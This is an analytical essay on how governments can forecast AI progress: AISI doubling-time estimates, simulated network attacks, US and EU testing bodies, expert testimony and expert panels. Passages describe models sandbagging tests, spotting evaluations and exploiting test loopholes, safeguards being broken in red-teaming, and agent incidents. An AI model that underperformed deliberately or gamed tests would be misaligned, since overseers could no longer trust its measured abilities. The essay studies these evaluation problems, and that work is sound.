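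In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI describes this as an acceleration, but some of the change may come from the choice of period. The data for the 8-month estimate seem to go back to early 2023, while the data for the 4.7-month estimate start in late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering. The December report had also called 8 months an upper bound.

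An official who uses a doubling time to predict a date has to assume that the trend will continue. Suppose that, when Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, someone had asked when AI would reliably complete eight-hour cyber tasks. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would last until January 2029 at the 8-month rate and September 2027 at the 4.7-month rate. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, but even the faster rate would have put the date about 16 months too late.

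OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did much better than the curve predicted. AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The models were tested within a few months of each other, and their results fit either explanation. The difference matters for forecasts a year ahead. After an isolated jump, the task length would resume doubling every 4.7 months from its new, higher level, and would grow about sixfold in a year. If the doubling time had instead fallen to, say, 2.5 months, the task length would grow 28-fold.

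Testing later models would normally settle the question, but AISI's tests may be too easy for that. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, AISI cannot tell how long tasks would have to be before it began to fail, and a much better model would get almost the same score. When AISI removed the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a time horizon.

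The estimated doubling time for the period before Mythos Preview is more robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The two sets of tests require overlapping skills and cover many of the same models, so they are not fully independent. Still, their results make a doubling time of years unlikely.

AISI warned readers not to treat the December report as a forecast, and in May it said that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold. Others repeated the figures without this caution. IoT Insider reported a UK government warning to businesses in which officials described AI capability as doubling roughly every four months. But there is no unit for measuring AI capability in general, so it cannot be said to double. Nor can a business infer from longer time horizons that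 cyberattacks will become twice as damaging every four months.

Officials can make a more practical forecast from the lag between the best closed models, which companies run on their own servers, and open models, which anyone can download. The lag matters because users can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model. The December report used outside data to estimate the lag at 4 to 8 months. The AI Security Institute has since measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on its own cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An official who learned in April 2026 what Mythos Preview could do might have expected a comparable open model between August and November. The lag can change again, but officials can check a forecast a few months ahead soon enough to correct the next one.

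### The 32-step attack

Short cyber tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack on an organisation involves dozens of steps, each depending on the ones before it. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

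In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of AISI's separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

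Four months earlier, the December report had said that the best models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. This was presumably true of the models AISI had tested by then, which were those released up to October 2025. An official who still used it in a briefing the following spring would have been badly out of date.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that a company can improve a model noticeably without releasing a new one, so a government that tested only new public releases could miss the change.

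Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. The average number of steps completed is more useful for forecasting than the count of full attacks, because it was already rising before Mythos Preview, when no model had completed an attack.

The simulation is also easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute is now building simulations with active defences.

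### The American centre

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An executive order of June 2026 provided for voluntary evaluation and voluntary early access, so the centre depends on the companies' cooperation, as AISI does.

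The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Employing 20 specialists at $500,000 each would use the full $10 million.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent one in November.

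The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without new results, anyone using the tests to follow the pace of AI soon has outdated information. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to about 2.4 times its original length in six months. The centre may still be testing models and telling officials what it finds, but legislators and outside experts cannot see the results or check them for errors.

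In October, according to CNA, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press later reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the administration had asked centre officials to report informally to a White House office.

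Critics told the agency that findings might be changed or played down to suit the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, from being nearer to the president. Both could turn out to be right. A director of policy who gets results early can act on them sooner, but a forecast that passes through political staff before anyone else sees it is harder to trust, whether it predicts fast or slow progress. Publishing on a fixed timetable would reduce this distrust while still letting the director act early.

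Congress may establish the centre in law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One draft bill would authorise $100 million a year, ten times the present amount and more than AISI's planned £60 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a spending bill. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for an administration to close, but would not stop directors from leaving.

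### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office relies less on companies' voluntary cooperation. Since August 2026 it has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do so when a company's documents do not show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk at European level, for example after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

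The British arrangement has one advantage over the EU's, which is that AISI's agreements are most useful before a company puts a model on the market. The Office's power is weakest then, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development at that stage. A company might also use a model internally for a long time, or never sell it in Europe. If the most capable systems increasingly stay inside the companies that build them, an agency that can examine only marketed models will record each advance later than it happened.

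Even with its legal power, the Office could help with forecasting only if it tested models routinely, and not just when it suspected a breach. An enforcement case concerns one company's model and one suspected problem, whereas estimating a doubling time requires running the same tests on every leading model for several years. The Office would need permanent testers or a standing arrangement with outside ones, and the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

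### Dependence and turnover

Companies give AISI access voluntarily, so one that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, which might tempt AISI to soften them. AISI has said publicly that it got round the safeguards of every system it tested, which is some evidence that it has not done so. But in the December report it deliberately avoided comparing named companies, and it labelled the two models with very different safeguards only as A and B. AISI's 2026 publications do name the models with the strongest cyber abilities. However, a high cyber score may embarrass a company less than weak safeguards do, and can even serve as advertising, so naming Mythos Preview is not a hard test of AISI's independence.

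British policy is creating another kind of dependence on AI companies. The government is setting up a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, compared with £120 million of new money for AISI. The credits may well speed up useful research, but relying on them gives the government more to lose in a dispute with the companies.

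Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains as vice-chair. One departure is weak evidence about staff turnover in general, but her two jobs had connected the people who run the tests directly to the prime minister's office. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser when it announced the change.

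The American centre has suffered more from turnover because it is smaller and has lost leaders faster. An institute with 100 technical staff can usually continue a series of tests when one person leaves, but in a team of 20, that person may be the only one who knows how a test works.

### Today's systems and next year's

Models' scores on AISI's tests partly reflect the skill of AISI's own engineers. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and divide up a job. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold could also match the older one's performance with about 13% of the tokens. Criminals or a foreign government might make similar improvements after a model's release, so a test shortly before release can understate what the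 model will eventually do.

This forces AISI to choose between two aims. To compare models over time, it has to keep the scaffold and token limit the same, even though this holds back the newest models most. To measure how dangerous a model is now, it should give the model the best tools and a high token limit. Its network simulations allow 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the time-horizon tests, and it expects models would do even better with more. The restricted tests are better for judging the pace of progress, and the generous ones for judging the present threat. Mixing their results in a briefing could make a higher token limit look like a sudden leap in ability.

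A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but as of December 2025 it had not found a model doing so without being told. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a more complicated task. If capable models began to sandbag undetected, the measured trend would flatten just as the real danger increased, and forecasts based on that trend would predict dates that are too late.

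Harder tests are part of the solution, and AISI is developing them. But it takes time to design a task that would occupy an expert for a week, and then to find experts willing to do it. When the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, tests that are four times too long for today's best model will be about the right length in nine or ten months. An institute that starts new tests only after models have mastered the old ones will usually be behind.

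AISI could also learn more from its existing tests by recording its curve's prediction for each new model before testing it, then publishing the prediction beside the result. The predictions for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both have missed by a wide margin in the same direction. After ten models, officials would know the typical size of the error, which they can't learn from a doubling time.

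### Staff or contractors

A government could pay outside organisations to test AI systems instead of hiring its own testers. These organisations can offer higher salaries than the civil service and start sooner than a department that must first create and fill posts. The Pentagon's Responsible AI posts, for example, went unfilled for a long time. A government can also replace a contractor whose tests have fallen behind. Outside organisations can develop methods good enough for a government institute to adopt, as METR has.

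The main argument against relying on contractors is that somebody in government still has to understand what they deliver. METR disclosed how much its results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. A contractor under pressure to provide a single number might not disclose this, and an official without technical colleagues would not know to ask. Contractors may also want work from the companies whose models they test, and they may lack clearance to see secret information about who is trying to misuse AI. If a government changes supplier every few years, it also risks losing the continuous series of results needed to track a trend.

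The American experience complicates the case for permanent staff, however. An in-house centre can stop publishing when its leadership or the politicians overseeing it change, while an outside organisation with a contractual right to publish could keep publishing. This is a good reason to include that right in any testing contract.

A sensible division of work is for permanent staff to own the tests, keep the results and explain them to ministers, while contractors build new tasks and supply extra people at busy times. AISI already does some work with outsiders. It has more than £15 million for research grants, and it has used data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to break AI safeguards.

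Timing human experts is a particularly good job for contractors. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest cyber tasks, which strongly influence the estimates for the newest models. If ten experts attempted each task, at 8 to 12 hours per attempt, the work would take 480 to 720 hours. At £150 an hour, it would cost at most £108,000, less than 0.2% of a £60 million budget.

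## Testimony, briefings and public statements by individual experts

Ministers and legislators also ask individual experts directly, in hearings, private briefings and commissioned reviews. An expert can explain an argument, answer follow-up questions and describe work that no published test covers. But the date an expert gives for the arrival of advanced AI is one person's judgement, and whoever chose the expert may already have had an answer in mind.

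### Britain's Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research. Its head, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent opinion of the field and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, as one of the field's founders pointed out (McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*). Lighthill was open about this. In the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), he called his part the view of a "lay person" after two months of reading and correspondence. His expenses covered 39 whole days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40, according to the historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*

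Lighthill approved of advanced automation and of computer models of the brain. He dismissed the work meant to connect them, which he called building robots and which included general problem-solving. He found that programs did well when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject. More general programs ran into what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 options at each step, looking four steps ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight steps ahead means checking about 656 billion. A computer 900 times faster could look only two steps further in the same time.

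Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He compared such predictions with the hopes of researchers who had entered the field around 1950 and 1960, and concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

Lighthill was right about those dates, but some of his reasons turned out to be wrong. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", yet in the 1990s American banks began using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also thought programs could learn to recognise spoken words only if the vocabulary was very small. Today's most general systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and programmers put in little knowledge by hand.

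The council published the report with replies from four specialists. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that basic AI research had its own aim, to find the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour, and that the work Lighthill favoured would struggle without such research. Sussex had one of Britain's two main AI groups, so Sutherland had an interest in the outcome. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill.

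Although the replies were published, British universities and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an overview that accompanies the report online. Many accounts say the government used Lighthill's findings to justify ending support for AI at most universities. The next large British programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982.

Historians dispute how much of this Lighthill caused. Agar found that the council had steered him at the outset, although the report appeared to be independent. The council also seems to have been worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025). If so, the report may have repeated the council's own doubts under a famous name, and the council might have cut funding without it. Lighthill and Donald Michie were both defending their own records when they later discussed the report. Lighthill claimed in 1982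 that it had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh, the other main centre, by allowing the university to reorganise. Michie, whom the reorganisation pushed aside, was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

Lighthill's forecast did not settle whether to fund AI research. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000 and said that nobody should base research decisions on such speculation. But basic research can take decades to produce results, so someone certain in 1973 that general AI would not arrive before 2000 could still have had good reason to fund work that might lead to it later.

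### The European Commission's "next year"

In a speech about the EU budget on 20 May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, a far earlier date than most surveys gave. When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, people thought this would happen only around 2050.

That November a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, objecting that it had no scientific basis and repeated the marketing claims of American technology companies. When asked for its evidence, the Commission had cited its staff's professional knowledge, a literature review and public statements by company chief executives. Those statements are evidence of what the companies say they expect, but not independent evidence of when the technology will arrive.

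It is hard to say whether she was right, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test and the evidence is mixed. By late 2026 the best models could complete some week-long software tasks but still did badly at work that calls for judgement.

Von der Leyen was arguing that the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and lasts seven years, should leave room for developments that nobody could foresee. She did not need a date for the arrival of advanced AI to make that argument. Uncertainty supports it better than a confident prediction does, because a government that knew the date could plan for it.

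### The White House in 2025

Officials in Washington reached nearly the opposite conclusion that same year. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards AGI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief AI adviser, said the predictions of people who feared AI catastrophe had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had now effectively been proven wrong, according to Lovely in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article.

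Forecasts of AGI by the end of 2025 were wrong, but a disappointing product is weak evidence against forecasts for 2028 or 2030. GPT-5 disappointed mainly by comparison with its publicity. Lovely notes that it achieved the best results on benchmarks even though many users considered it a step back. METR's time horizon rose with GPT-5 and grew even faster over the following year, so an official who took the White House view as a forecast of slow progress would have been badly misled.

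### Hinton's year and Kokotajlo's 50%

The warnings had become much more urgent by September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit).

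Hinton was giving a deadline for legislation, so reporting it in a briefing note as a date for superintelligence would be inaccurate. He said that predicted arrival times had fallen from perhaps 30 or 50 years to "only a few years" among many researchers. Some researchers do predict this, but the headline dates from AI Impacts' latest survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were still well over a decade away.

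In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ and train radiologists, and a health ministry that had followed his advice would now be short of them. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but a radiologist's job includes much else, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly.

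If Hinton's deadline is right, Congress has little time. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about eight months before that deadline. Democrats will control it and want to regulate AI, but legislators have not agreed on what a law should include or whether it should override state rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even the EU's hurried changes to its AI Act took seven months. A senator who believed Hinton would therefore need to know which safeguard should come first.

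Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasting model appears above, gave a Senate subcommittee a more precise forecast on 30 September. He said that AI companies are starting to train AI to do the whole research process, and that he would guess "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that they succeed (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The forecast includes a specific event, a probability and a date 27 months away. It also implies an even chance that the event will not have happened by then, which is easy to omit when repeating the testimony.

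His testimony and the AI Futures Project's model are largely the same evidence, so an official should not count them as two sources. The project's forecasts also assume no government slowdown. If his 50% figure does too, it is his estimate for a future in which senators reject his own proposals. One of these was to cut the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. He did not give the senators a second probability for a future with that cut, which would have been more useful to them than the first.

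### The president's answer, and the warnings since

More than 1,300 computer scientists had also signed a letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in. They deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. A letter like this shows that concern is widespread, but it cannot show what share of computer scientists agree, because people sign only if they agree.

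Asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that the United States might fail to "win AI" against China. He was not disputing anyone's timeline, and an earlier date would probably not have changed his mind. People who see AI as a race have more reason to hurry if advanced AI is close, whereas people who fear losing control have more reason to slow down. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took a slightly different position in October, saying that the AI laboratories must own their risks and that the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

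On 5 October three former AI researchers, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, testified to New York City Council. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September and previously worked at OpenAI. According to OhmyNews' *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, he said there had been a milestone of building an automated AI researcher in about 2027 or 2028, and that this was not decades or even five years away. Coxon can testify from experience that such a milestone existed, but that does not show that a company will meet it, and companies have an incentive to set ambitious targets.

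The third witness, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said later that month that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away (NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*). He also said that AI capabilities are "spiky", with models already superhuman in much of mathematics but weaker at common sense. Saying that superintelligence "could" arrive in that time is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% chance. The headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, published by Defense One on 19 November, has the same problem. It says that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which gives the early end of a range but not the middle.

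The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more explicit about the uncertainty in *AI #195* on the same day. He wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not. He added that Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at the American government's AI testing institute, had warned about this on a podcast.

Many of the most quoted figures are estimates of danger and contain no date for a capability. Turner, for instance, gave a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. AI would first have to become powerful enough to do this, so an official can infer that Turner sees at least a one-in-three chance of such AI within ten years. If he thought that such AI would kill everyone half the time, the implied chance of its arrival would be two in three. Without his estimate of how likely such AI is to kill everyone, nobody can tell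 whether he expects powerful AI soon or expects it to be very dangerous.

By early December Sanders was calling AI a national emergency and demanding a pause. That week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than an essay. But six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling time, which gives a government little time to act.

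### What companies say about automated research

Witnesses who expect very fast progress often point to AI that improves AI. Hinton told reporters that "AI is designing better AI". AI companies are the main source of evidence on how far this has gone, and each has defined its own measure.

Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models, either Claude or related ones, to rate Claude's contribution.

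A 26% share does not make research 26 times faster, or even twice as fast. Suppose it is a share of working time and that AI does that part instantly. The rest still takes as long as before, so the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

At a 90% share the limit would be 10, so automating the last few tasks raises the limit much more than automating the first few. The calculation may understate AI's present effect, because researchers also use Claude for work it does not lead and may run experiments they would otherwise have skipped. Still, it shows why an official should ask how much research speed has changed, as well as what share of the work AI leads.

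OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's own measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. If that was still true when the measured success rate on such tasks reached 35%, the agents were completing fewer than 18% of them without help.

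Outsiders have checked only parts of this, and Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from METR's October review. Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents with its agents, and for only six days on its premises. That investigation was about safety, but it shows that the company controls what outsiders can examine.

Companies also speak to governments in private, where nobody can check what they say. A congressional committee, by contrast, can publish a witness's forecast and compare it with events. Michael Garcia, who was a policy official at the American cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives had called the president to complain about possible new policies, and that the president then changed or dropped them.

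### Private knowledge and motives

Insiders know things that surveys and public tests don't capture. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the model's explanations. This is useful first-hand evidence of how AI research is now done. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, because a researcher can see what today's model does but not where the next obstacle will be. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, someone who left a year ago last worked with systems that could handle tasks an eighth as long as today's systems can.

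Motives can distort testimony in either direction. A company that says AGI is near may attract investors and staff, and may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic had a particularly strong reason to impress investors in autumn 2026, because it was preparing for its stock-market listing on 19 November. A company that says the danger is remote may hope to avoid regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Campaigners find it easier to win support for a pause if people think time is short.

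A witness's motive affects how likely they would be to make a statement if it were false, though it does not make the statement false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive early. If an executive would predict early AGI 90% of the time when it was coming and 80% of the time when it was not, the prediction should raise the official's estimate only to about 33%. A witness who would lose money by making the same prediction might make it 40% of the time when early AGI was coming and 10% of the time when it was not. That witness's prediction should raise the estimate from 30% to about 63%.

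Sacks dismissed Coxon's warnings as a coordinated media operation designed to scare the public. Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi notes, which makes a financial motive less plausible. Giving up the money would show that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about when advanced AI will arrive.

Sceptics deserve the same examination. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to found a company developing a different kind of AI, so he gains if investors believe him. He is also making a claim about a method, not about when advanced AI will arrive. It could still arrive early if he is right about language models and his own approach works quickly.

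Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called the AI 2027 scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", The Independent reported. He is known mainly for criticising claims about AI, as Kokotajlo is for his early forecasts. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the length of tasks AI can complete has since grown several hundredfold. He also questioned AI's reliability in that essay, and his case there is stronger because models still make mistakes that a competent person would not.

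Inviting more witnesses helps less than it might seem, because many of them read the same charts and talk to the same people. If n witnesses are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent witnesses. Six witnesses with a correlation of 0.6 are worth only one and a half. The three former employees who spoke in New York all came to warn about AI, and Kokotajlo had given the Senate much the same message five days earlier. A committee would learn more by replacing one of them with an informed sceptic than by adding a fourth former employee.

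### Questions for any witness

A committee can improve testimony at almost no cost by sending every witness the same questions beforehand and publishing the written answers:

- What exactly will exist on the date you give, and what test would show that it has arrived? Will it be inside a laboratory or in wide use?
- By what years do you put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%? If you say that something "could" happen, how likely is it?
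- What does your forecast assume about investment and regulation, and how would it change if we adopted the policy you recommend?
- Which of your claims come from things you saw yourself, and when did you see them? Who outside your organisation has checked the evidence?
- What did you predict three years ago, and where did you write it down?
- What could happen in the next 12 months that would move your date by at least two years?
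- What shares, funding or employment do you have that depend on this subject, and which policies do you campaign for?
- Which well-informed person disagrees with you most, and what is their best argument?

Some good witnesses will be unable to give three dates, and the committee should let them say so instead of pressing them for false precision. Others may be bound by confidentiality agreements, and the committee could hear them in a closed session where a government tester could check their claims. The committee should also record who proposed each witness and what instructions they received, which would have been useful to know about Lighthill. When a witness returns a year later, the clerk can provide last year's answers for comparison.

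## Expert panels that report to governments

Governments can also ask a group of experts to agree on a single text. An official then doesn't have to weigh Hinton's deadline against LeCun's doubts alone, because the members have already debated the question. But if the members disagree about a date, they can most easily reach agreement by leaving it out.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

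Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a summary of research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how they produced the second:

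1. More than 30 writers draft the chapters from existing research.
2. Outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
3. A combined draft goes to senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an advisory panel whose members are nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.
4. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they find appropriate. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result, as he did for the interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

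The national nominees therefore have no veto, and neither do OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all reviewed the draft. This lets the writers be franker than if every government had to approve each sentence. But the text does not bind any government, even one whose nominee commented on it. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models.

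### What it says about progress to 2030

Bengio and colleagues think anything from "incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration" is plausible for 2030. They find little agreement among experts on which path is most likely, and give no probabilities for the four OECD scenarios that illustrate the range.

The chapter behind that sentence reports that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The writers expect that neither chip production nor energy will stop this growth before about 2030, but they are less sure about money and data. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in computation, the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and companies could cut back if revenue disappoints. Developers are also close to using up the high-quality text on the public internet. Even when a capability exists, its use can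 lag. Medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

The main reason to expect acceleration is AI that speeds up AI research. The report cites METR's pilot survey, in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in 2018–2024, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI came to outperform people on month-long research projects. An official will find these numbers more useful than the headline range, although they come from only 18 people.

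Review by many experts does not catch every problem. The chapter's key findings include a projection that training computation could grow 125-fold by 2030, but a few pages later the figure is roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the writers seem to have used different starting dates. An official who quoted the lower figure would report about one twenty-fifth of the growth given by the higher one.

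### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's basic problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. A government that acts early may adopt measures that are unnecessary, ineffective or even harmful, and then struggle to remove them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to AI's risks.

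Safety testing illustrates the risk of acting early. Suppose a 2024 law had required every new model to pass a particular test before release. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Companies would still have to run the required test, but a pass would mean less than when the law was written.

In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Waiting for proof of the danger would have been risky, because that proof might have come only from an attack. The stakes are even higher for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them.

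The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the problem more starkly: governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to act has passed. This version mentions only the risk of waiting. Officials should also consider the risk of acting too early, because otherwise people can use the dilemma to justify any measure proposed early enough.

### Out of date within months

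The International AI Safety Report is hard to keep current. The first edition came out in January 2025, and the team had to publish updates that October and November. The second edition came out in February 2026 and covers only research published before December 2025.

One projection in the second edition soon proved too slow. Bengio and colleagues took METR's 80% time horizon, which was then about half an hour, and assumed that it would keep doubling every seven months. AI would then manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 3.1 hours in about spring 2027, but METR reported that figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, three months after the edition came out.

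The writers also listed "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. In November METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with a 50% success rate. The two statements are compatible, because an AI that fails half the time on well-specified tasks cannot be relied on to carry out a project on its own. But an official who copied the list into a briefing in December 2026 would give a misleading picture of how close AI was to doing so.

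Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time. A government testing institute can do that better than a panel, because a panel has to wait for others to publish results, and its members then have to agree on what the results mean.

### The comparison with climate science

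The usual model for these panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels need credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments. He cites climate change and biodiversity as evidence that balancing the two can lead to collective action.

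The AI panels work in roughly the same way as the IPCC. The IPCC assesses published research instead of doing its own, has outside experts review its drafts, and writes reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

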